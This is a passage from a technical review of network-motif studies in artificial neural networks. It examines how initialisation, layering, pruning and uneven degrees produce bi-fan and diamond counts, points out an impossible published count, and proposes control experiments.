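The next table gives the average motif counts for an untrained network with these numbers of connections, wired at random within the layers, and for random networks with similar degrees but no layers. The averages use the same approximation as the third section. The Z-scores assume that the standard deviation of each random count is the square root of its average. The true standard deviations are probably somewhat larger, which would make the Z-scores lower.

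| Share kept in the three layers of weights | Bi-fans, layered | Bi-fans, no layers | Z | Diamonds, layered | Diamonds, no layers | Z |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal: 10%, 10%, 10% | 10 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Xavier: 21%, 34%, 52% | 324 | 150 | 14 | 430 | 87 | 37 |
| Even: 26%, 26%, 26% | 433 | 227 | 14 | 279 | 66 | 26 |

The Normal network has a flat profile and the Xavier network a sharp one, as Zambra and colleagues found, though neither has learned anything. Doubling the standard deviations would still leave the Xavier network with scores of 7 and 18. The network in the last row has as many connections as the Xavier network, but they are spread evenly. Comparing the two shows that most of the difference between the schemes comes from the total number of connections. The uneven spread matters mainly for diamonds, because it puts more connections in the later layers that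 complete them.

These are calculations, not results from the study, and they count each pattern as a whole. Splitting the patterns by sign and strength would lower all the scores but should not make the Normal network's profile sharper than the Xavier network's.

The same rule would have a more extreme effect in the digit network, keeping about 14% of the untrained Xavier connections from the image to the first hidden layer but 61%, 67% and 78% in the next three layers of weights.

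### Did the sharper profile speed up learning?

Networks that started with a sharper profile also learned faster, and Zambra and colleagues suggest that the early motifs helped them do so. The paper's text and a figure caption are inconsistent about whether the Xavier or orthogonal scheme was fastest, but Normal was clearly slowest. If they are right about the motifs, an initialisation designed to contain useful ones could make training more efficient.

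Three schemes are too few to support this, and the size of the weights offers a simpler explanation. The main network multiplies a signal by a weight in each of its three layers. The Xavier weights are 2.0, 2.6 and 3.8 times as large as the Normal ones, so the untrained network's output totals are about 19 times as large. The error signal that adjusts the first layer of weights passes back through the other two layers, so it is about ten times as strong with Xavier weights. Small weights would therefore slow learning and, because of the shared cut-off, also flatten the profile, without either effect needing to cause the other.

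One could distinguish between the explanations by rearranging the starting weights within each layer, which changes the motifs but not the sizes of the weights. *Leveraging network motifs to improve artificial neural networks* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) later examined performance more directly, analysing 882,000 motifs to find out how different kinds of three-unit motif affect it.

### Could training still have produced some of the motifs?

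Comparing the same network before and after training would get around the problem if the number of connections between each pair of layers stayed the same, as the layers themselves do. The shared cut-off makes that unlikely.

Under the Normal scheme, the cut-off must have been about 0.164 to keep 10% of the untrained weights. If the height of the trained weight distribution at that cut-off was 0.55 of its peak, the pooled standard deviation was 0.15, up from 0.1 at the start. Given the reported sizes of the surviving weights, the trained networks must then have kept roughly a quarter of their connections. Training would have moved the network from the first row of the last table to something like the third, raising the bi-fan's score from 2 to about 14 and the diamond's from 4 to about 26. Strengthening weights in completely random places would have the same effect. Under the other schemes,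 the weights grew by less than 10%, so we'd expect the profile to change little, and it changed little.

The differences between networks trained on the two data sets have the same weakness. Training on the tree enlarged the weights more than training on the clusters did, so the tree networks probably kept more connections.

A learned surplus is still possible, and the tree data give a specific reason to expect one. The top node and its left child always have the same value, and the right child always has the opposite value. Training changes a weight in proportion to the value of its input, so a hidden unit's weights from these three inputs always change by the same amount, apart from the sign. If training makes two hidden units respond strongly to one of the inputs, both will tend to have strong weights from all three, which creates three bi-fans. The clusters data could produce more, because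 two hidden units that detect the same group of eight inputs could have strong weights from all eight, forming C(8,2) = 28 bi-fans.

To look for such a surplus, a researcher could keep the same number of the strongest connections between each pair of layers before and after training, then compare both graphs with random graphs that have the same layers and node degrees. The untrained graph should score about zero under the Normal and Xavier schemes, confirming that the comparison works. A high score after training would be evidence of learning. But if the extra bi-fans joined inputs that always change together, they would reflect duplicated information in the data rather than any particular usefulness of the bi-fan as a circuit.

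## Does pruning produce motifs that belong to the task?

Pruned networks contain patterns that random networks with the same layers do not reproduce, so layering alone cannot explain them. But the largest study, of 350 networks trained to control a simulated moth, mainly shows that some units kept many more connections than others. The study covers only one task, and at least one of its published counts is impossible.

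### Motifs in 350 flight controllers

Zahn and colleagues gave each network 10 inputs, hidden layers of 400, 400, 400 and 16 units, and 7 outputs. The inputs describe how the moth is moving at the start of a short flight and where it ends up. The network predicts the forces and the twist of the abdomen that would get the moth there, along with its final velocities. The training data came from 10 million simulated flights.

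The networks started from different random weights. Zahn and colleagues used magnitude pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero. At each stage, up to 98% pruning, they compared every network with 1,000 random networks from a layered null model.

| Pattern | Compared with random networks | As pruning continues |
|---|---|---|
| Three-unit chain | Scarce | Score steady from about 88% |
| Four-layer chain | Scarce | Score levels off |
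| Converging, two inputs | Abundant | Score still rising at 98% |
| Converging, three inputs | Abundant | Score still rising at 98% |
| Diverging, two outputs | Abundant, Z about 20 | Score peaks at 76% |
| Diverging, three outputs | Abundant | Score levels off |
| Bi-fan | Abundant, Z about 20 | Score levels off |
| Diamond | Abundant | Score still rising at 98% |

At 98%, the average Z-score of every pattern was above 10 or below −10. This is better evidence than the 2020 study's because the real and random networks have the same layers, so something other than the layering must have produced the scores.

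### What the scores measure

The random networks did not keep the units' degrees, which alone determine the number of converging and diverging patterns. For n units with an average in-degree of m,

converging pairs = (n × m² / 2) × (1 + c² − 1/m)

where c is the standard deviation of the in-degrees divided by their average. The layered null fixes n and m, so a surplus of converging pairs can only mean that c is larger, or in other words that the in-degrees are more unequal. The same formula with out-degrees gives the diverging pairs.

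The surpluses may also be small even where the Z-scores are high. If 2% of the connections survive in every layer, random networks contain about 26,000 diverging pairs, with a standard deviation of about 160. A Z-score of 20 then corresponds to a surplus of 12%, barely above the 10% that the original definition of a motif required.

Unequal degrees also raise the number of bi-fans and diamonds, so their scores may have the same cause.

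### Why chains are scarce

The sum of k_in × k_out, which gives the number of three-unit chains, can be rewritten for a hidden layer of n units:

chains = n × (average in-degree × average out-degree + covariance)

The layered null fixes the average numbers of inputs and outputs per unit, and the covariance between them in the null is zero on average. Chains are scarcer after pruning than in the null, so the covariance there is negative, which means that units that kept many inputs tended to keep few outputs.

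With 2% of connections left in every layer, about 94% of the chains in the random networks run through the second hidden layer, where the average unit has eight inputs and eight outputs. The chain score therefore mostly measures how the number of inputs covaries with the number of outputs across the units in that layer. Only 6% fewer chains than expected would produce a Z-score of −10.

Training might have produced the negative covariance by making some units gather signals and others broadcast them, but at least two more mundane explanations are possible.

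These networks pass each unit's total input through the inverse tangent function, which is nearly a straight line for small values. If a unit's total input is small, halving all of its incoming weights and doubling its outgoing ones would therefore hardly change what it contributes. But magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, would then remove more of the unit's incoming connections and fewer of its outgoing ones.

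The other is that pruning leaves dead ends, which are units that still have inputs but have lost all their outputs. Zahn and colleagues removed connections out of units that had lost all their inputs, but they do not describe removing connections into dead ends. A dead end with 20 inputs adds 190 converging pairs to the count and no chains.

Zahn and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the chain Z-score, which levels off at 88% sparsity. They conclude that the network needs a minimum number of chains to perform its function. But the number of chains keeps falling after the score levels off. Between 88% and 98% sparsity, the share of surviving connections falls from 12% to 2%, so the expected number of chains falls by a factor of about 36. Since the Z-score stays steady, the actual number must fall by about as much.

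A fairer test of the chains would keep each layer's lists of in-degrees and out-degrees but pair them at random, because unequal degrees make the chain count vary more by chance than it does in the layered null. If the real count were still unusually low, chance pairing alone would not explain the negative covariance. The consistent sign across 350 networks suggests that it does not, though it does not suggest that flight control is the reason.

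### An impossible count

For one of the networks pruned to 98%, Zahn and colleagues report 64,249 converging pairs and 64,182 converging triples, in which three units connect to a fourth. At least one of these counts must be wrong.

About 6,610 of the network's connections remain. They form 64,249 converging pairs, each consisting of two connections into the same unit. The average connection therefore shares its target with 2 × 64,249 / 6,610 = 19.4 others.

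The fewest triples occur when the units that still have inputs all have the same number of them, here 20.4. Each pair can then form a triple with any of the other 18.4 inputs. Every triple contains three pairs, so the total is

64,249 × 18.4 / 3 ≈ 395,000

The published figure is less than a sixth of the minimum number of triples. Unequal in-degrees would produce more triples than this minimum, and the minimum would be higher if the clean-up left fewer than 6,610 connections.

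The reverse calculation also fails. To have almost equal numbers of pairs and triples, each unit would need about five inputs, which give ten pairs and ten triples. Reaching 64,249 pairs would then take about 6,400 units, but only 1,223 units in the network can receive connections.

The published pseudocode has the correct formula for triples, C(n,3), so the mistake is probably in the program or the text. The program may have skipped units with fewer than three inputs but still applied the formula for pairs. The two counts would then differ by the number of units with exactly two inputs, and a difference of 67 is plausible. This error would also explain why the pair and triple scores look so alike, which Zahn and colleagues attribute to the patterns themselves. *Sparse deep neural networks for modeling physical and biological systems* (Zahn, 2023), a dissertation that contains an earlier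 version of the study, gives the same two counts.

The pseudocode is also inconsistent about what the rows of a mask stand for. It counts three-unit chains by multiplying each mask by the next one, which works only if the rows stand for sending units. It counts four-layer chains by multiplying the masks in reverse order, which works only if the rows stand for receiving units. Because the layers have different widths, a program could not run both calculations as written. If the rows stand for receiving units, the labels "converging" and "diverging" are swapped.

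Zahn and colleagues have put their code on GitHub. Before relying on the converging and diverging scores, readers should check both points in the code and recompute the triples from the masks.

### How much of the network still works at 98%?

The pruning method comes from an earlier study of the same task, *Pruning deep neural networks generates a sparse, bio-inspired nonlinear controller* (2022), in which Zahn, Bustamante and colleagues pruned 1,320 networks of the same shape. They set an error limit of 0.001, a little above the median error of 0.00079 before pruning. For 858 of the networks, 93% was the highest sparsity at which the error stayed within the limit. Only five networks stayed within it at 95%.

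*Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning* (2026) describes a similarly sharp collapse in a fully connected network and a convolutional one, again with magnitude pruning and retraining. The motif scores at 98% may therefore come from networks that could no longer do the task well.

The number of connections in each layer supports the same conclusion. At 93% sparsity, every layer in the 2022 study kept about 7% of its weights. If the later study also pruned the layers equally, 98% sparsity would leave about 80 connections into the first hidden layer, 3,200 into each of the next two, 128 into the last hidden layer and 2 into the outputs. At least five of the seven outputs would then have no incoming connections and would give the same value whatever the moth was doing. If the remaining connections were otherwise evenly spread, only about a sixth of them would have any route to an output.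 Most of the motifs counted would then be in connections that could not affect the network's behaviour.

The clean-up could distort the scores too. With 80 connections into the first hidden layer, at least 320 of its 400 units have no input, so the clean-up deletes all their outgoing connections. The surviving connections are then concentrated on a few units, even if the network has learned nothing.

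Suppose a program prunes an untrained network at random to 98%, cleans it up in this way, and compares it with random networks that have the same number of connections spread over all the units. By a rough calculation, its Z-scores would be about 45 for diverging pairs and 24 for three-unit chains. The real chain scores are negative, so the clean-up cannot explain why chains are scarce. But it could easily produce a surplus of diverging patterns unless the random networks were cleaned up the same way. The paper refers readers to its supplement for how it cleaned the networks and generated the random ones, but the supplement describes only the counting.

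Some results hold without the 98% networks. The scores moved away from zero early in pruning, and the score for diverging pairs peaked at 76%, when the networks still worked well. Working networks evidently end up with unequal degrees, but the scores at 93% or below are a better guide to them than the more extreme scores at 98%.

### Do unequal degrees come from the task?

Zahn and colleagues treat the similarity of the 350 profiles as a sign that motifs may encode what the networks do. The networks started from different weights, so something they shared must have shaped the profiles. But they shared an architecture, an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and a pruning rule, as well as a task.

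Large networks also tend to have similar motif profiles for purely statistical reasons. In the example above, the number of diverging pairs varies by only about 0.6% from one random network to another. In *The Graphon Limit Hypothesis*, Pham, Ta and colleagues (2025) propose that as layers widen, the masks from any one pruning method approach a fixed pattern of connection probabilities. That pattern depends only on the architecture, the sparsity and the method, and it determines how common each motif is. Their experiments with four methods, in layers of up to 2,000 units, support this. They pruned the networks before training, so the result may not apply to the moth networks, but it shows that a stereotyped profile does not require a learned task.

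Some pruning rules create unequal degrees by themselves. *Pruning at Initialisation through the lens of Graphon Limit* (2026) analyses a rule that, in a network with one hidden layer, scores each incoming connection by its own weight multiplied by the hidden unit's output weight. Units with large output weights therefore keep more inputs, which produces extra converging patterns before any training. Magnitude pruning of starting weights drawn independently from a single distribution amounts to random pruning, so it doesn't favour any unit. Training or the clean-up must therefore have contributed to the inequality in the moth networks.

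That still doesn't make the inequality specific to flight. In *Heterogeneous Connectivity in Sparse Networks*, Tomczak (2026) measured how unequal in-degrees become under RigL, a training method that repeatedly removes weak connections and adds new ones where they would reduce the error fastest. The table gives c, the measure of inequality in the formula for converging pairs.

| Task | 80% sparsity | 90% | 95% | 98% |
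|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Handwritten digits | 1.62 | 2.43 | 3.48 | 5.49 |
| Items of clothing | 1.68 | 2.52 | 3.61 | 5.71 |
| Letters and digits | 1.68 | 2.53 | 3.64 | 5.69 |
| Forest type | 1.26 | 2.10 | 3.17 | 5.13 |

The three image tasks used almost the same architecture and ended up with almost the same inequality in in-degrees, wherever the connections started. At 90% sparsity, a c of about 2.5 gives 1 + 2.5² ≈ 7 times as many converging pairs as equal in-degrees would. A researcher who had studied only one of these tasks could have mistaken that surplus for something specific to the task. Inequality is about 4% lower for handwritten digits than for the other two at every sparsity, so the task may have a small effect. It is lower still for forest type, but that network also had only 54 inputs instead of 784, which Tomczak considers the reason.

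Tomczak also tested whether the inequality was useful. With fixed masks at 90% sparsity, accuracy stayed within 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points of the full network on every task, whether the in-degrees were equal or very unequal. Under RigL, accuracy improved by 0.16 to 0.49 points on three of the tasks when networks started with the inequality that training would eventually reach. Tomczak concludes that which units have many connections matters more than how unequal the degrees are.

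*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) found that pruning by magnitude left in-degrees fairly even but made out-degrees uneven, much more so with the Adam optimiser than with plain gradient descent. The moth networks also used Adam, but it was their converging scores, which depend on in-degrees, that kept rising. The difference could come from the task or the architecture, or the labels could indeed be the wrong way round.

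Changing the pruning rule can reverse the effect. *Node pruning reveals compact and optimal substructures within large networks* (2025) removed whole units instead of individual connections, and the remaining units' degrees became more similar.

The best evidence that pruning preserves something about the task comes from particular units. In all 858 networks that reached 93% sparsity in the 2022 study, pruning had disconnected the same input, the initial rotation speed of the moth's head and thorax. Zahn and colleagues suggest that the other inputs made it redundant. *Sifting out the features by pruning* (2021) found that image networks that still performed well after heavy pruning had more connections to the centre of the image, while in less effective ones the connections were spread more evenly.

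A motif count discards this information because it does not record which input a connection comes from. In the moth networks, the inputs would also contribute only about 1% of the expected diverging pairs, so pruning could disconnect the same useless input every time and hardly change the score.

### The missing controls

The moth study has no comparison that varies the task while keeping everything else the same. Four additions would make its results much easier to interpret:

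- **Untrained networks.** Pruning them by magnitude in the same steps, with the same clean-up but no training, would show how much of each score the procedure produces by itself.
- **Random pruning with retraining.** Zahn and colleagues suggest this themselves. If the scores disappeared while the networks still worked, the task would not need the motifs.
- **A second task.** The networks would need the same layers, optimiser and pruning schedule, and inputs with similar statistics. One option is to keep the flight data but ask for different outputs.
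- **A layered degree-preserving null.** This would show whether bi-fans and diamonds are more common than the degrees imply.

The second task is the most important of these. With 350 networks for each task, a researcher could compare the difference between tasks with the variation within each one, at a sparsity where both sets of networks still work. If the profiles overlapped, they would reflect training and pruning in general. If they differed, the researcher could then check whether the difference remained against the degree-preserving null, since one task might rely on fewer inputs than the other. Even if it remained, it would not show that the motifs help the network. Testing that requires changing the wiring and measuring performance, for example by shuffling the mask. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020) found that shuffling reduced accuracy when the mask was chosen after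 training.

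## What would starting a network with rare motifs show?

A network that began with very few bi-fans and diamonds would probably gain many of them during training. Random changes to its weights would also add many, so the experiment can separate learning from layering only if it includes such changes as a comparison. Nobody appears to have published this experiment, although a search of preprints can miss work that uses other terms.

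### The original proposal

In the December 2019 preprint of their study, Zambra and colleagues suggested starting a network with the motifs that were rarest in their results and checking whether training replaced them with the common ones. They wrote that this replacement would be "a clear sign" that the common motifs mattered for learning, and would also refute combinatorial bias. The published version keeps the proposal but omits the claim about refutation.

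Layering could explain a change in the motifs even though the layers stay the same during training, which their reasoning seems to rule out. The architectural explanation concerns which arrangements are most numerous. If almost every way of placing strong connections between two layers creates bi-fans, then almost any change to an arrangement without bi-fans leads to one with them. Both explanations therefore predict that the rare motifs will give way to common ones.

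Take the 20 units of one layer and the 10 units of the next, and call a connection strong if its weight is among the largest fifth by size. There are 200 connections, so 40 are strong. The number of bi-fans depends on where they are:

- If each connection has a 20% chance of being strong, there are C(20,2) × C(10,2) × 0.2⁴ ≈ 13.7 bi-fans on average. Fixing the number of strong connections at exactly 40 lowers this to 12.1.
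- If each sending unit has strong connections to two random targets, there are 4.2 on average. Ten targets form 45 pairs, so each of the 190 pairs of sending units has a 1 in 45 chance of sharing both targets.
- If each sending unit has a different pair of targets, there are none.

The last arrangement is possible because there are more pairs of targets than sending units. But if each sending unit is assigned a pair at random, all 20 pairs will differ only about once in 150 tries.

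### How quickly random changes restore bi-fans

Suppose a network's 200 weights follow a bell curve, and we call the largest fifth strong. Each sending unit has strong weights to a different pair of receiving units, and each receiving unit has four strong inputs. We then add an independent random number, also from a bell curve, to each weight and relabel the largest fifth as strong.

| Size of the random change, relative to the starting weights | Strong connections that stay strong | Average bi-fans afterwards |
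|---|---:|---:|
| No change | 100% | 0 |
| One quarter | 83% | 4.8 |
| One half | 68% | 8.3 |
| Equal | 47% | 11.8 |
| Far larger | 20% | 13.7 |

A random change as large as the starting weights restores 86% of the usual number of bi-fans, without any data or task. A researcher who saw the same rise during training could easily conclude that learning had undone the network's unusual wiring.

Much of this rise comes from changes in the degrees. Every sending unit started with exactly two strong connections, and random changes make those numbers uneven again, which creates bi-fans. We can remove this effect by comparing two starting networks with identical degrees, one with no bi-fans and one with about 2.5, the average for networks with these degrees.

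Let r be the chance that a strong connection stays strong and q the chance that a weak one becomes strong. Because all the degrees match, the two starting networks contain the same number of every smaller piece of a bi-fan and differ only in the number of complete bi-fans. The expected difference between them shrinks to (r − q)⁴ of its original size. For a random change equal in size to the starting weights, r is 0.47 and q is 0.13, so only about 1.4% of the difference remains, even though the old and new weights still have a correlation of 0.71. The bi-fan arrangement disappears much faster than the individual connections do because it depends on four of them at once.

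### Building the start

A program can make bi-fans and diamonds scarce by rearranging ordinary starting weights:

1. Draw the weights at random in the usual way, and mark the largest fifth between each pair of layers as strong.
2. Choose two strong connections between the same two layers, A → B and C → D, such that A → D and C → B are weak.
3. Exchange A's two weights, so that A → D becomes strong and A → B becomes weak. Do the same with C's two weights.
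4. Keep the exchange if it lowers the total number of bi-fans and diamonds. Otherwise undo it, except for an occasional exception that stops the search from getting stuck.
5. Continue until the total stops falling.

The exchanges preserve the exact set of weights between each pair of layers, which matters because the size of the weights affects how fast a network learns. They also preserve every unit's number of strong inputs and outputs, so any shortage of bi-fans comes from how the strong connections are arranged and not from unusually even degrees, which account for most of the fall from 13.7 to zero in the example.

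A network cannot always start with zero bi-fans. Suppose each of the 31 inputs in the main network has four strong connections to the 20 units of the first hidden layer. Those units have 6.2 strong inputs on average, so at least one has seven or more. Seven of its inputs have a total of 21 other strong connections to the other 19 units. At least two of those connections must therefore repeat a target, and each repeat completes a bi-fan. Random targets would give about 88 bi-fans, so a start with even ten or twenty would be very unusual.

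The experiment also needs a typical start, made with the same number of exchanges but without selecting for fewer motifs. Each exchange gives B and D different incoming weights, which could itself affect learning. *Is Newborn Wiring Special?* found a similar problem in brain-derived networks, where 28% to 75% of the apparent advantage of adult brain wiring, depending on the null model, came from which connections carried which weights.

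Starting with more bi-fans than expected by chance would also be useful. In the 20-to-10 example, the receiving units could form five pairs, with four sending units connected to both members of each pair. This gives 5 × C(4,2) = 30 bi-fans with the same degrees. Random changes would reduce that number, so if training preserved it, drift could not explain the result.

All the starting networks should use the same freshly drawn random weights. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* first compared a network with a fly's wiring to a random network by starting both from weights that had been trained on the fly's wiring. After five updates, the fly network's loss, a measure of its error, was 0.184 lower than the random network's. When both started from the same random weights, it was 0.002 higher.

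### Four ways to change the weights

Each starting network would then go through four conditions: training on the true labels, training on shuffled labels, training on a second task, and random changes as large as those made by training.

**Random changes** to the starting weights show how far drift alone would restore the motifs. The researcher measures how much training changed the weights between each pair of layers, then adds random numbers of that size to a copy of the starting weights. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (Frankle, Schwab and Morcos, 2020) uses a similar measure to compare ways of disturbing image networks early in training. Larger disturbances generally led to lower accuracy (correlations of about −0.7), but some disturbances of similar size had very different effects.

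The share of strong connections that training replaces may matter more for motifs than the average change. A second version of the control could therefore replace the same number of strong connections at random. *Self-regulated emergence of heavy-tailed weight distributions in evolving complex network architectures* (2025) uses a related control that rewires the network at random instead of in response to its activity.

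Unlike independent random changes, training changes weights in a coordinated way. After a single example, each weight changes in proportion to the sending unit's activity multiplied by the receiving unit's error signal. If two active units each connect to the same two units with large error signals, all four weights change substantially at once, which can produce a bi-fan. *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs* (2020) found that the learned changes in recurrent networks were low-rank, meaning that a few coordinated patterns of this kind accounted for most of their effect.

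One way to allow for this is to put the learned weight changes in a table, with a row for each sending unit and a column for each receiving unit, shuffle the rows and columns, and add the result to the starting weights. The shuffled changes are just as coordinated but no longer match the units that produced them. If the shuffled changes restore as many bi-fans as real training does, training adds its usual bi-fans regardless of what the starting network lacked.

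**Shuffling the labels** removes the relationship between inputs and classes but leaves the inputs and training procedure unchanged. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that image networks could still fit completely random labels with the same training settings, though they took longer to start improving. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training on random labels can speed up later learning of real ones. A motif that appears with both real and shuffled labels may therefore still help the network fit data.

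*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) found that weights moved further from their starting values as the share of random labels grew, especially in large training sets. A network trained on shuffled labels could therefore recover more bi-fans just because its weights moved further, so it needs its own set of matched random changes.

The small data sets from 2020 complicate this control. The clusters data have only one distinct input per class, so giving each input a different label only renames the classes. In the tree data, shuffling the labels of individual examples would give identical inputs conflicting labels, which no network could fit. A better method would assign a random class to each of the 16 distinct inputs and give every copy of an input the same class.

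*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) shows what such controls can reveal, although it measured clusters and not motifs. A cluster is a group of units connected strongly to each other and weakly to the rest of the network. After training on 60,000 random images with random labels, the networks performed no better than guessing, and after pruning they were no more clustered than networks with the same weights shuffled within each layer. With only 3,000 images, all ten networks trained without dropout (a method that randomly switches off units) memorised the labels, and each was more clustered than all 320 of its shuffled versions.

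So training produced clusters even when the network learned meaningless labels, but not when it failed to learn. If bi-fans behaved the same way, they would result from fitting data in general and not from solving a particular task.

**Training on a second task** would test whether the motifs depend on what the network learns. The second task should use the same inputs, because input features that always change together can create bi-fans under any labels. In the tree data, four left-or-right choices lead to each of the 16 inputs, and the first two choices determine the class. In the second task, the last two choices could determine the class instead. Showing all 16 inputs equally often would give both tasks four classes of equal size.

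Studies that change the inputs along with the task are harder to interpret. *Motif-topology improved Spiking Neural Network for the Cocktail Party Effect* (2022) trained networks whose units communicate in brief pulses. Different three-unit patterns became prominent for images of digits and for spoken digits, but the difference could come from the data rather than the task.

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) made a closer comparison using pairs of images placed side by side. In one task, both images belonged to the same class and the network had to name it. In the other, the network had to add the two class numbers and give the last digit of the sum. The adding task produced more clustering relative to shuffled weights. The researchers had predicted this because the task allows separate groups of units to process the two images.

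### What to measure during training

At regular intervals, the researcher would count the bi-fans and diamonds among the same number of strongest connections between each pair of layers. Comparing these counts with those from randomized networks that have the same layers and degrees would separate out the effect of uneven degrees. The loss and the number of updates needed to reach a chosen loss would show whether the starting motifs helped.

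If the loss falls to its final level before the bi-fans return, the network did not need them to learn the task. If the bi-fans return first, they could have helped, but the growth of a few useful weights could also have caused both their return and the drop in loss.

The next table covers the main outcomes.

| Outcome | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Training restores the motifs no more than matched random changes do | Drift towards typical arrangements is a sufficient explanation |
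| Training restores more than random changes do, by similar amounts with true and shuffled labels | The inputs, the training procedure or fitting data in general creates motifs |
| Training restores more with true labels than with shuffled labels, after allowing for drift | The relationship between inputs and classes affects the motifs |
| The two tasks lead to different counts from every start, after allowing for drift | The motifs depend on the task |
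| Training preserves a high count that random changes destroy | Learning maintains the motifs, though not necessarily because they are useful |
| The count stays low and the network learns equally well | The task does not need the usual number of motifs |
| The count stays low and the network learns more slowly | The missing motifs may be useful, if the starts do not differ in other ways |
| The count stays low because the weights barely change | Nothing about either explanation |

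The case for function would be strongest if training raised the motif count above the level produced by drift, the size of the increase depended on the task, and networks that started with few motifs learned more slowly until the motifs appeared. Even then, a researcher would have to remove the motifs from a trained network to find out whether it was still using them.

### Networks whose weights barely move

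Large starting weights can make the experiment uninformative. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (2022) describes a small network whose input-to-hidden weights stayed close to their starting values when those values were large. Almost all the learning happened in the output weights, which is called lazy learning. With small starting weights, all the layers changed substantially, which is called rich learning, but the network learned much more slowly.

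Width has a similar effect. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* found that the total distance travelled by the weights stayed about constant, or fell, as layers became wider. In a layer with n inputs and n outputs, typical starting weights have a size of about 1/√n, so their combined size, the square root of the sum of their squares, is about √n. If the total distance stays constant, making the layer 100 times as wide cuts the change relative to the starting weights to a tenth. A network started with rare motifs could then keep them through training only because few strong connections changed places.

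If the rare motifs survived training, the network could still depend on its starting arrangement. *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs* kept the learned changes but shuffled the starting weights. Performance became much worse, except when the starting weights were very weak, because the networks had adapted to their starting weights without replacing them.

Very small starting weights cause the opposite problem, because learned changes soon overwhelm the arrangement the researcher imposed. The researcher could use a pilot run to find a scale at which perhaps two-thirds to four-fifths of the strong connections survive training. By the calculation above, random changes would then leave between about a tenth and a third of the original difference between two starting networks with the same degrees. That remainder would be small but measurable with enough runs.

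### Choosing the cut-off

An arrangement with few bi-fans among the strongest 20% of weights may have a typical number among the strongest 30%, because the exchanges did not control where the additional connections went. The network also uses its weaker weights. If the weights follow a bell curve, the largest fifth accounts for only about 65% of the sum of their squares. The researcher should therefore make the motifs scarce at several cut-offs and report the results for all of them.

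Keeping a fixed number of connections between each pair of layers avoids the shared cut-off problem of the 2020 study. Another option is to train the network by reordering a fixed set of weights, as in *Neural Networks Trained by Weight Permutation are Universal Approximators* (2024), where only a few scaling factors in the output layer can change in value. A shared cut-off would then keep the same number of the reordered weights throughout training. The results might not apply to ordinary training, but they would show whether learning favours bi-fans when it can change almost nothing except how the weights are arranged.

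### Fixed and trainable masks

The setup so far keeps weak connections, which training can strengthen. If the researcher instead deletes them and fixes the mask, a network that starts with no bi-fans can never gain any. This version can test whether the missing motifs affect learning, but not whether learning would restore them.

A trainable mask lets connections appear and disappear while keeping the network sparse. *Deep Rewiring* (2017) does this by combining gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights to reduce error, with a random walk through possible weights and connections. In theory, it samples networks according to how well they fit the data and match a stated preference for certain kinds of wiring.

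One control would be to run the same procedure with the data switched off. It would then sample networks according to the wiring preference alone, much like the task-free sampling proposed earlier for small networks. If networks that start with few bi-fans ended up with the same number of them with and without the data, the task would not be needed to explain why bi-fans return.

### Motifs also change how signals spread

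A network that starts with rare motifs may differ from a typical one in more than its motifs. In *How Connectivity Structure Shapes Rich and Lazy Learning in Neural Circuits* (2024), Liu, Baratin and colleagues started recurrent networks with an unusually large number of chains. This lowered the effective rank of the weights, meaning that a few patterns of activity dominated how signals spread. Networks with a lower effective rank generally changed more during training, even when their starting weights had the same overall size. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) also found that low-rank recurrent networks began with poorer representations of the task and changed them more.

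Bi-fans are tied to the same property. The singular values of a table of weights measure how strongly it amplifies different patterns of input. In a mask of ones and zeros with fixed degrees, each additional bi-fan raises the sum of the fourth powers of the singular values by four, while the sum of their squares stays the same. In the 20-to-10 example, the sum of the fourth powers is 200 without bi-fans and 320 with 30 of them. Changing the number of bi-fans in such a mask therefore always changes how it amplifies signals.

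With real weights, each bi-fan contributes four times the product of its four weights. If positive and negative weights are equally common and independent of the arrangement, these contributions cancel on average. The researcher should check that they cancel, and compare the singular values of the different starting networks before training. Otherwise, a difference in learning speed might have little to do with bi-fans as circuits. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) suggests that such network-wide properties may determine computation more directly than motifs do.

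### How many runs would it take?

With exactly 40 strong connections placed at random, the number of bi-fans in the 20-to-10 example averages 12.1, with a standard deviation of about 4.65. If training adds three more bi-fans than matched random changes do, the experiment would need about 15.7 × (4.65/3)² ≈ 38 networks in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

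Three starts and three kinds of training, each with a matched set of random changes, make 18 combinations, or 684 networks in total. Only half of the networks need training, and networks this small train quickly. By comparison, Frankle and colleagues repeated their experiments five times, and Liu and colleagues used ten runs for each setting.

Each run should also use a new random arrangement. *Is Newborn Wiring Special?* found that a single random placement of the weights added noise of about one Z-score unit, enough to reverse the apparent effect of the wiring for some people, so the study averaged over at least 25 placements. If every run used the same rare arrangement, it would be unclear whether the result came from its motifs or from some other peculiarity.

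### The closest existing experiments

Liu and colleagues came closest to the proposal, because they imposed an unusual number of motifs at the start and then let the networks train freely. But they added motifs instead of removing them, and they measured how much the weights and internal representations changed, not whether the extra chains remained after training.

All 350 networks in the moth study started from ordinary random weights. Zahn and colleagues attribute the similarity of the networks' profiles to training, but their study cannot show whether training would produce the same profile from an unusual start.

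Filan and colleagues started networks with an unusual structure. They randomly assigned hidden units to groups, then strengthened the connections within groups and weakened those between them, keeping the average size of the weights the same. After normal training, these networks were more clustered than networks with ordinary starting weights, and almost as accurate. So a structure imposed at the start can survive training even if the task doesn't require it.

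A shortage of bi-fans would probably be much less durable than clusters. Random changes to the weights multiply the surplus of strong connections within a group by r − q, but they multiply a difference in bi-fans by (r − q)⁴. When the changes are as large as the starting weights, about 34% of the imposed clustering would remain, compared with 1.4% of the difference in bi-fans.

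## What happens when wiring is shuffled, built in or removed?

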